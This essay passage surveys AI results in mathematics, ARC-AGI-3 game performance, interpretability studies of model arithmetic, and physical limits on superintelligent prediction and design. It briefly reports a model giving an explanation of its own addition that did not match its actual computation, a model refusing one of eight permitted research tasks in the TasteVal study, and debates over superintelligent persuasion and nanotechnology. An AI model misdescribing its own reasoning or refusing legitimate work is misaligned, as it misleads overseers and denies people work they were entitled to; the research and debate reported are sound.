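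Seven months later, OpenAI's next announcement about an Erdős problem held up. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. Four points form four such pairs if they are the corners of a unit square, and five if they form two unit equilateral triangles that share a side. For large n, a square grid gives many unit pairs if its spacing is chosen carefully. On a grid of whole-number coordinates, most points have 12 others at a distance of exactly 5 (four along the axes and eight at offsets such as 3 across and 4 up), so shrinking the grid by a factor of five gives about six unit pairs per point. On larger grids, other distances give more pairs per point. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that the number of pairs per point would always grow more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

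The model disproved Erdős's conjecture with an arrangement that used tools from number theory. The Decoder reports that Bloom had singled out the conjecture a month earlier as a problem that had resisted proof for decades, and that he co-signed the mathematicians' companion paper. OpenAI says the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, which it had tested on a collection of Erdős problems without any special system for searching through proof strategies.

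The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objects that the result could still be a product of search. OpenAI had probably tried many Erdős problems before solving one, and a mathematician later reproduced the result with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which anyone could use. This is a fair criticism of how much the announcement said about the new model's ability. But if a public model could reproduce the result, the chance of success per attempt on this problem can't have been tiny, at least for someone who already knew that the conjecture was false. In that case, the search was mostly over which problem to try, and a list of problems is a very small space to search.

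### Local smoothing and invariant subspaces

On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. A wave that comes to a focus can become extremely concentrated for a moment, but the conjecture says that it is much less concentrated at a typical moment. As a crude example, a wave that reaches 100 times its usual height for a thousandth of the time, and otherwise keeps its usual height, has an average height only about 10% above the usual one. The hard part is proving a precise bound of this kind for every wave, in any number of dimensions.

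IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026) gives a detailed summary of OpenAI's statement, which reports an AI proof of the local smoothing conjecture in all dimensions. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. In 2025, Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case of the related Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a region can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. The Kakeya conjecture follows from the AI result. The key step in the AI proof is an auxiliary differential equation that the model constructed. The Lean version was ready the next day. The summary doesn't give the number of attempts or the computing time, so readers can't tell from it how much searching the model did to find the equation.

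More is known about the steps that led to Anthropic's result on invariant subspaces. A linear transformation of the plane that doubles every horizontal distance and triples every vertical one moves points on the horizontal axis only along that axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. A quarter turn has no invariant line with real coordinates, but it has one if the coordinates can be complex numbers, as does any linear transformation in finitely many dimensions. Mathematicians wanted to know whether an invariant subspace also always exists for transformations of infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. The transformation may not lengthen any list by more than a fixed factor, and the subspace must be closed, meaning that it contains the limits of its own sequences.

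Many transformations of this kind obviously have invariant subspaces. For example, moving every entry one place to the right and putting a zero at the front always produces a list that begins with zero, so the lists that begin with zero form an invariant subspace. Anthropic's model Claude built a transformation with no invariant subspaces except the zero list alone and the whole space. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) describes it as the limit of transformations assembled from finite blocks, each of which turns any list into zeros if applied often enough. The proof is five pages long.

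On 5 November, while working on the problem, Claude read a construction from one of OpenAI's October results, which had settled an easier version. OpenAI's construction kept its blocks apart. Claude instead linked copies of one block through small disturbances, and it had the proof by 14 November. It had adapted a very recent idea from another AI system to solve a harder problem. Nine days is much longer than a lookup takes, although it isn't clear how much of that time Claude spent computing.

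The checker was especially valuable here because mathematicians had already claimed to prove the opposite answer. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof in 2013 but withdrew it when someone found a gap, and Per Enflo published another in 2023. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt Anthropic's Lean proof, ran it through three separate checkers and confirmed that the Lean statement is the intended one, so Enflo's answer must be wrong.

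Anthropic disclosed how much work went into one other result, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Claude raised the lower bound on the proportion of zeros that lie on a particular line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Later AI results have raised it further. Anthropic says the model combined two recent lines of research with a paper from 2000, and that the work took two sessions and 31 million tokens of output, the length of a few hundred books.

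### Searches with an answer that is easy to check

Search plays a larger part in problems whose solution is an object instead of an argument. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B, and number theorists look for points on it whose coordinates are fractions. The curve y² = x³ − 2 passes through the point (3, 5), since 27 − 2 = 25. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at x = 129/100 and y = 383/1000, so a known point can be used to find another. The rank of a curve is the number of independent points needed to generate all the others in this way, apart from a finite number of exceptions.

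Noam Elkies found an elliptic curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29 in 2024. Spider's Web's *Matematycy bili ten rekord latami. Claude potrzebował kilku dni* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, Ava Howell and an internal version of Claude found a curve of rank at least 30 on 20 August 2026 and one of rank at least 31 three days later. Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* shows that the prompt was fairly simple. It defined rank and asked for a curve of rank at least 30, with a file containing five coefficients and the x-coordinates of 30 independent points. A computer can check such a file quickly, even if the search took a long time.

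Quanta Magazine reported in November that the record had risen to 32 and that these searches used a technique Elkies had pioneered in 2006. His technique begins with a family of curves that all have many independent points (17 in his case) for a known reason. Mathematicians then use a quick calculation to pick out the curves most likely to have extra points and examine only those. This is heuristic search in almost exactly Newell and Simon's sense, with a heuristic devised by humans. The AI systems applied it faster and further than people had, but the records are poor evidence of new ideas.

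The mathematician Andrew Blumberg took a similar view of another counterexample. In July, Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which says that any set of polynomials meeting a certain condition can be reversed. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, Blumberg says we learn "essentially nothing" from the result, because there are a lot of polynomials and machines can check them more easily than people can. But there are too many for machines to check them all. Three polynomials in three variables, with terms up to the fourth degree, have 105 coefficients. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^50 combinations. A model could have narrowed the search with symmetries or other known structure, but doing that well requires mathematical judgement.

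The separate roles of recognition and search are clearest in a puzzle from cryptography. Since 2000, much of the internet's security has relied on curves that the US National Security Agency derived from unexplained numbers called seeds. Some people suspected a back door. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model traced most of the seeds in less than half an hour. It guessed that a programmer in the 1990s would have used a standard random number generator of the time, and tested 34 combinations. One of them, the C function lrand48, explained why certain bits were always zero. Claude then ran the generator backwards and recovered ten starting times between May 1997 and April 1998.

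The generator's usual starting procedure accepts only about 4.3 billion values, so a determined person with an ordinary computer could have searched them at any time in those 25 years, but people lacked the right guess. Many believed a story that the seeds came from scrambling a joke sentence, which left them with endless sentences to try.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

Models can learn from the enormous amount that mathematicians have written down. ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to remove most of that advantage. Each of its games comes without instructions, so a player has to press buttons, work out what they do, guess the goal and reach it. The games rely only on basic notions such as objects. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that people received the same information as the models and had one attempt at each game. At least two people beat each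 game.

When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the leading models scored less than 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Under the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its private reasoning between moves and summarises the conversation when it becomes too long.

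ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has the most detailed comparison, for the version released in September:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The same model with the same training produced both columns, so a difference in prior knowledge can't explain the gap. A model that keeps losing its conclusions has to work them out again, and the adapted runs used about half as many tokens on the games that both setups solved. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so the score of 96.7% suggests that keeping a good record of the game accounts for much of the improvement.

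Memory had held back earlier models too. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official setup and 38.3% when OpenAI changed two settings, though on a different set of games. OpenAI says the official software had been discarding the model's reasoning and cutting off the oldest part of its history. Some of the model's apparent failures to learn therefore happened because it had lost earlier information. The standard score is still informative, because deciding what to write down is part of learning, and people do it without special settings.

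GPT-6 Astra also needed little experience. With the adapted setup and maximum effort, on 96% of levels it used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it used about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to continue to need fewer actions than AI. The learning program that Dubey and colleagues tested in 2018 had needed over 1,000 times as many actions as people. Astra was compared with members of the public, not expert gamers, but the result supports Yudkowsky's view that ordinary human performance is well short of what the evidence allows.

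In its notes, the model invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, which control moved which part and what order of moves it planned. When ARC Prize let it write and run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze with guards, added rules for combat and then for moving patrols, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. It worked out the rules from a small number of observations, turned them into a simulation and searched inside that, whereas programmers give a chess program the rules and the simulation.

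ARC Prize cautions that the games, unlike most of the world, are deterministic and have closed-ended goals. People also designed the games for people to solve, so the hidden rules are short, and a model can rely on that. Within those limits, the results still contradict the strong claim that a system stops trying when nothing matches its prior knowledge.

### What happens inside the models

A model can write out careful reasoning and still compute each step by a crude method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues looked for the parts of several language models that do simple arithmetic. They found that a small share of the models' neurons each responded to some pattern in the numbers and made certain answers more likely. They found neither a general procedure for addition nor a store of memorised sums.

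Suppose a model has to add 47 and 85. One neuron might raise the probability of answers between 120 and 139, another of answers that end in 2, and a third of multiples of three. Each is nearly useless alone, but 132 is the only number that fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues called this a bag of heuristics. When they disabled the neurons for one type of heuristic, the models got worse mainly at the sums to which that heuristic applied, which is good evidence that the models relied on those neurons to do the sums.

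In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of it estimated the rough size of the answer while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer must end in 5. When asked how it had done the sum, the model's answer described the method taught in schools, in which the 1 is carried. This explanation did not match the model's actual computation, which is a reason to be cautious about the explanations that models attach to their proofs.

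In the same year, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found a more orderly method in three mid-sized models. The models represent numbers partly as positions on circles, like hours on a clock face, and add two numbers by combining the rotations. On a circle with ten positions, numbers ending in 7 and 5 combine to give 2, whatever their tens digits are. A model that works this way would be expected to contain neurons that favour answers ending in 2. Some of the apparently separate heuristics may therefore be parts of one procedure, and whether a researcher sees a single rule or a collection of heuristics may depend on how closely they look.

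All three studies examined single sums that a model answered without writing anything down, in models much weaker than those of late 2026. With long reasoning, a limited set of heuristics can carry out a general procedure, because the model can write down intermediate results. Adding two numbers of any length takes only 200 facts, the sum of each pair of digits with and without a carried 1. A model that reliably recalls those facts and keeps the digits aligned can add 50-digit numbers it has never seen. The orbit transformer that Vafa and colleagues tested learned task-specific heuristics instead of a law of gravity, but it could not write down intermediate results to help it derive one.

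So evidence of heuristics inside a network doesn't settle whether the whole system can reason in general ways, but it does suggest where to expect errors. A heuristic can fail on an unusual case without any sign in the model's text, and a long argument has many steps where this can happen. This is another reason why the strongest results come from a subject where arguments can be checked exactly.

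### Did new ideas appear?

The best-documented results combine recognition and search, as the decoding contests did. The models recognised relevant earlier work, tried variations on it and discarded those that failed. Neither lookup nor brute-force search alone explains a five-page proof that improves on a month-old construction. The proportions vary. The Erdős episode of 2025 was almost entirely lookup, while the elliptic curve work was mostly search.

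Mathematicians disagree about whether the models have contributed ideas of their own. Much of the disagreement concerns OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A group of AI agents settled in less than four days whether smooth flow can break down, a question that had been open for about 90 years. In El Mostrador's *La IA podría reescribir las matemáticas como las conocemos* (2026), Benjamin Antieau points out that the agents followed a path mathematicians had been developing for years. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford thinks AI has expanded what people can prove but not the range of ideas they can explore.

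Those comments predate the October releases, and they set a high standard. Human mathematicians also build on one another's work, and few of them ever open a new field. By the ordinary standard of a research paper, linking copies of one block to rule out every invariant subspace is a new idea, and so is an auxiliary equation that nobody had written down. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* reports that GPT-5 had already surprised the mathematician Johannes Schmitt in 2025 by solving an open problem with techniques from a different part of algebraic geometry. A system with very wide knowledge should have its largest advantage over specialists in transfers like this, which require only that knowledge and trying unlikely combinations.

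None of the cases yet resembles the invention of calculus or general relativity, which introduced new concepts that other people went on to use, but it may be too early to tell. James Maynard of Oxford says in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that people have found it very difficult to extract any understanding from the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof. The proof may contain a powerful new concept that nobody has found yet.

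Borrowed ideas are also hard to identify. Melanie Wood, one of the mathematicians who commented on the unit distance proof, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the literature contained very similar ideas, which the model had not credited. A model can reproduce material from its training data without being able to identify the source. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, OpenAI left it to outside experts to credit the researchers and techniques its models had drawn on for the October results in computer science and physics. Until they do, nobody can say exactly how much of each proof is new.

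## When thinking must wait for experiments

A computer can check a mathematical proof without any new information about the world, which is partly why AI models have done so well in mathematics. Checking a weather forecast, a new material or a medicine requires new information, because some of the facts that decide the outcome may be missing from all existing data, and others may be too small to measure.

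### How chaos limits a forecast

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. A simple example is a number between 0 and 1 that doubles at every step and loses its whole part, so that 0.6 becomes 1.2 and then 0.2. Suppose the number starts at 0.301 and a forecaster measures it as 0.300:

| Step | Forecast | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.204 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.816 |
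| 6 | 0.200 | 0.264 |
| 7 | 0.400 | 0.528 |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0.056 |

The forecaster knows the rule exactly and makes no arithmetic mistakes, but the forecast is worthless by step 8. If we write the number in binary, each step deletes its first digit. Someone who knows the first 10 digits can therefore predict about 10 steps, and each further digit adds about one more.

More generally, if an initial error e doubles every T days, and the forecast is useful until the error reaches E, the forecast lasts for

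T × log₂(E / e)

days. Halving the initial error, which takes one more bit of precision, adds one doubling time. Instruments a thousand times better add about ten doubling times, and instruments a million times better add about 20.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has used this result against the idea that a superintelligence would have practically unlimited power. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) give two reasons why a superintelligence might be hardly better than people at a task. The task may be so easy, like tic-tac-toe, that people already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that nothing can do it well. They put long-range prediction of chaotic systems in the second group. After about 10 days, for example, weather simulations become less accurate than a guess from historical climate records.

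More intelligence can't remove the initial error completely, because quantum mechanics rules out perfectly precise measurements. If the error doubled every second, an error the width of an atom, about 10^-10 metres, would grow to more than a centimetre in 27 seconds.

The real atmosphere may be even harder to predict than the formula suggests. Edward Lorenz, one of the founders of chaos theory, argued in 1969 that errors grow faster in small eddies than in large ones. In the standard theory of turbulence, each halving of the size of the smallest eddies that instruments can resolve adds only about 63% as much forecasting time as the halving before it, so the total gain from repeated halvings can't exceed 2.7 times the gain from the first.

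Some features of a chaotic system are still predictable. In London next year, July will probably be warmer than January, even though nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular day. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed, but they add that in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

They also think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for chaos in the weather. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, but only in some conditions, and researchers don't know how much this affects the brain as a whole.

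### Acting without a long forecast

An agent doesn't have to predict a system that it can keep correcting. Suppose someone can measure the doubling number to within 0.001 at each step and then nudge it toward a chosen path. An error of 0.001 grows to 0.002 before the next measurement, and the nudge brings it back down. The number stays within 0.002 of the path indefinitely, although an uncorrected forecast fails by step 8. The controller needs about one new bit of information per step to replace the one that doubling destroys.

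In 1990, the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that tiny, well-timed pushes can hold a chaotic system in a regular cycle. In such a system, a small push now has a large effect later, which ruins forecasts but also makes this kind of control possible.

An agent can also avoid depending on the forecast. A farmer who can't predict the rain can build a greenhouse, and someone trying to persuade a stranger can listen to the stranger's objections instead of predicting them all. Heninger and Johnson claim only that unpredictability makes "precise, long-term control" of a person harder, and a persuader may not need that kind of control.

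These replies greatly weaken the argument that unpredictability keeps people safe, but they don't show that a mind could work everything out beforehand. A controller needs sensors, a way to act on the system, and time to see what each action did. It has to work at the speed of that system, however fast it thinks. A long plan that can't be corrected along the way is still vulnerable to small errors.

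### Designing nanotechnology by thought alone

Yudkowsky's best-known example of a design that a superintelligence might produce with little experimenting is molecular nanotechnology. In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that tiny machines could build objects by placing molecules one at a time, with diamond-like carbon as an important material. A superintelligence that could design such machines and get them to copy themselves would no longer depend on human industry. Yudkowsky described this scenario using the phrase "diamondoid bacteria", and in 2023 titotal, the physicist who examined the falling apple, wrote a post about it.

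titotal found very little experimental work to build on. Researchers had used the sharp tips of scanning microscopes to move single atoms on surfaces, and theorists had simulated reactions that might add carbon to a diamond surface. But nobody had built even a simple three-dimensional diamond object this way, so a designer would be starting a long way from a working factory.

Simulation could in principle replace some experiments, because physicists know the equations that govern atoms and electrons, but those equations are hard to solve. The state of N electrons depends on 3N coordinates, so a table describing it with 10 values for each coordinate has 10^(3N) entries. Helium, with two electrons, needs a million entries, and methane, with 10 electrons, needs 10^30.

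Chemists use approximations that avoid such tables. The most common, density functional theory (DFT), works mainly with the overall density of the electrons. The computation it requires typically grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the number of atoms multiplies it by 8. For coupled cluster, a standard, more accurate method, the computation grows with the seventh power, so the same doubling multiplies it by 128.

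Suppose a designer can run 10^30 operations, a rough guess by one of titotal's readers at what might be available, and that a DFT calculation on 100 atoms takes 10^15. That would be enough for one calculation on 10 million atoms. To follow the atoms' motion for a microsecond, the designer would need about a billion calculations in a row, and 10^30 operations would then be enough for only 10,000 atoms. A bacterium contains tens of billions of atoms. Engineers would simulate the machine's parts separately, but they would then have to be right about how the parts fit together.

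DFT's errors are also large enough to matter. The rate of a chemical reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier the atoms must cross. An error of 0.1 electronvolts in the barrier is not unusual for DFT, and at room temperature it changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 50. When two reactions compete, that can be enough to make DFT predict the wrong main product.

A careful designer could choose reactions for which such errors don't matter. If the barrier to the wanted reaction is one electronvolt lower than that of a competing reaction, an error of 0.1 electronvolts still leaves the wanted reaction faster by a factor of more than 10^15. This margin works for the reactions the designer has thought of, but a competing reaction that nobody considered may still spoil the design.

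Readers of titotal's post argued about how far such methods could go. One sceptic accepted that an AI might develop useful shortcuts for simulating these machines, but not in a single leap without new experiments, and pointed out that people had been looking for better approximations for more than 80 years. Another reader replied that this doesn't show what a superintelligence could find. The reader suggested that it might notice patterns in existing data that are too complicated for people to see, restrict itself to structures that are easier to simulate, or prepare a separate design for each plausible answer to an open question.

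The second reader also compared the problem to protein folding, where AlphaFold succeeded despite the hardness proofs. The comparison is a fair reply to arguments based on the amount of computation required. However, AlphaFold learned from a large collection of measured structures, and no comparable collection exists for diamond machines.

A third participant proposed a thought experiment in which 10,000 of the smartest scientists and engineers, immortal and with perfect memories, think for a billion years. They can use 10^30 operations for simulations but can't run any interesting experiments. The participant guessed that this team would have about a 40% chance of designing working nanotechnology, and thought that a similar team with only the books and observations available in 1900 could probably reinvent most modern technology.

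The team would put in 10^13 years of work, roughly what the world's ten million or so researchers would do in a million years. It is hard to be confident that so much thought would fail. But even after a billion years of thinking, the team would not know the exact shape of the microscope tip used to build the first part, or which impurities were on the surface. Suppose the design relied on 50 independent predictions of this kind, each 90% reliable. All 50 would be correct only about 0.5% of the time. If the team could test each part as it was built, it would expect about five failures and could correct them.

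The disagreement is therefore mostly about how well a design can tolerate impurities and errors. If a superintelligence could find a design that tolerated all the plausible ones, it could skip most of the testing. Neither side could show whether such a design exists. The participant who proposed the thought experiment thought the answer mattered little to the danger from AI, because weaker systems would have made humans obsolete long before anyone built a mind that powerful.

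### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, tries to work out which limits would matter most in practice. He imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He doesn't expect the copies to transform the world within days, because intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", but he finds it equally implausible that they would add very little.

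Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and a laboratory that is waiting for its cells to grow gains little from hiring a cleverer scientist. He lists five things that can limit the returns to intelligence:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
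- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but not enough measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Even a very powerful AI could see only slightly further ahead in them than people can now.
- People impose constraints, such as laws, clinical trials and old habits.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

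Waiting for experiments can limit how much faster thinking speeds up a project. Suppose a project takes ten years, of which people spend eight thinking and two waiting for experiments. If thinking took no time, the project would still take two years, so it would go only five times faster. Making it go ten times faster would also require halving the wait.

Amodei nevertheless predicts that powerful AI could speed up biology at least tenfold and deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. He also thinks many of these discoveries come more from cleverness than from lengthy experiments. The same few researchers often make several of them, and some come surprisingly late. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but they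 took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

The CRISPR example is good evidence that useful ideas can go unnoticed in existing data. The pattern of repeated success is weaker evidence, because scientists who make one famous discovery usually get more money and better students for the next. Amodei also strongly doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, since some experiments would have to succeed on the first attempt.

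Amodei expects the limits to weaken over time. An AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires a live animal, or help build the instrument that collects the missing data. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter goes further and doubts that anyone can confidently rule out a way around most of these bottlenecks. Another thinks human-like robots alone could make real-life experiments at least ten times faster. Robots could certainly prepare samples faster and work at night, but they wouldn't make mice age faster.

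Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* makes the opposite criticism of the essay. It argues that many bottlenecks in biology are biophysical, not computational, and that researchers often can't predict the answers to questions that sound simple, such as whether bacteria will make a working protein from a particular plant gene. More than a hundred scientists are trying to build a virtual cell that would answer such questions on a computer, but they first need many more experiments to learn how real cells work.

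Amodei's account of these limits had changed little by 2026. That January, he repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the response time of the physical world might hold back powerful AI. But he has become more hopeful about simulation. In 2024 he presented it as an optimistic possibility that better models, perhaps including simulations, would reduce the need for repeated clinical trials. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that AI simulation or analysis, such as predicting toxicity or the right dose, may soon replace many slow and expensive steps in testing a drug. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would accept.

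His forecast remains just as ambitious. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* quotes an August 2026 post where he says it will be possible to cure most human disease in about five to ten years. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*, he had conceded in July that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress per year, and blamed the current models, researchers' ability to use them and the infrastructure around research.

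Anthropic works with drug companies and has an interest in optimistic forecasts, so its actions may be more informative than its forecasts. In September 2026 it confirmed that it had built a lab for physical biology experiments. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, its head of life sciences, says in Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* that the final test in biology "is still and will be for a while in real lab work".

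### Measuring the judgement of an experimenter

Amodei also suggests that AI could choose experiments more cleverly and learn more from each. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this ability in AI research, where an experiment usually means training a model and testing it. They wrote eight open-ended tasks on subjects such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts.

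The test divides the work between two agents to separate judgement from programming skill. The Researcher, which is the model or person being tested, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports the result. The Researcher then decides what to try next, until the experiments have used 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or five days have passed. The Researcher sees scores on one set of data, but the final score comes from a second, hidden set.

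Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt. The experts first spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the subject, then worked with the same Coder and budget as the models. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, equivalent to taking about 17 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37), mainly because the results varied so much between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks. The comparison was strict in one respect, since it compared the average of several model runs with the best expert's attempt. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

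The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 15 months. So far, better judgement has done more to reduce the computing they need to reach a given result than to improve their final results.

The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than this variation. Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. Both groups mostly combined or adjusted known methods.

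### Why fewer experiments is not none

An experimenter who already knows how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. Suppose 1,000 explanations are equally likely and each experiment has two possible outcomes. If the experimenter always picks experiments whose two outcomes are equally likely, each result provides one bit, and 10 experiments are enough. If the experimenter picks experiments whose outcome is 95% predictable, each result provides only about 0.29 bits on average, and about 35 are needed. Good judgement about which experiments to run therefore saves about 25, but it can't reduce the number much below 10 unless the experimenter has another reason to think some explanations more likely or can design experiments with more than two outcomes.

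Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the score of each of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs, given the scores of the experiments before it. They measured errors in units of the typical change from one score to the next. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61. The average error can't fall below 0.21, because training the same model again with different random numbers gives a slightly different score. The leading models had closed about half of the gap between 0.61 and 0.21, and if the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of it by about October 2030.

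Thinking for longer may also have slightly reduced the need for experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and decided in advance when to abandon a run. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 and its total cost by 53%, but the confidence interval for the efficiency gain includes 1, meaning no improvement.

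These tasks suit an AI better than most science does. Scoring an attempt typically took less than ten minutes, and the score was a reliable guide to success. When the researchers withheld the score on four of the tasks, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although with so few tasks this could be chance.

TasteVal also gives the Researcher a problem instead of letting it choose one. In 2026 Anthropic published a test that comes closer to measuring that choice, using 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the test's preferred answers about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so even experts often disagree about which project is better.

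Nobody has shown that the gain measured by TasteVal carries over to biology, but even if it did, researchers would still have to wait for experiments. Suppose a team needs 12 rounds of experiments on mice, one after another, and each takes four months. The work takes four years. An experimenter who was 2.3 times as efficient might need only five rounds, or 20 months. One who got everything right the first time would still need four months to confirm it.
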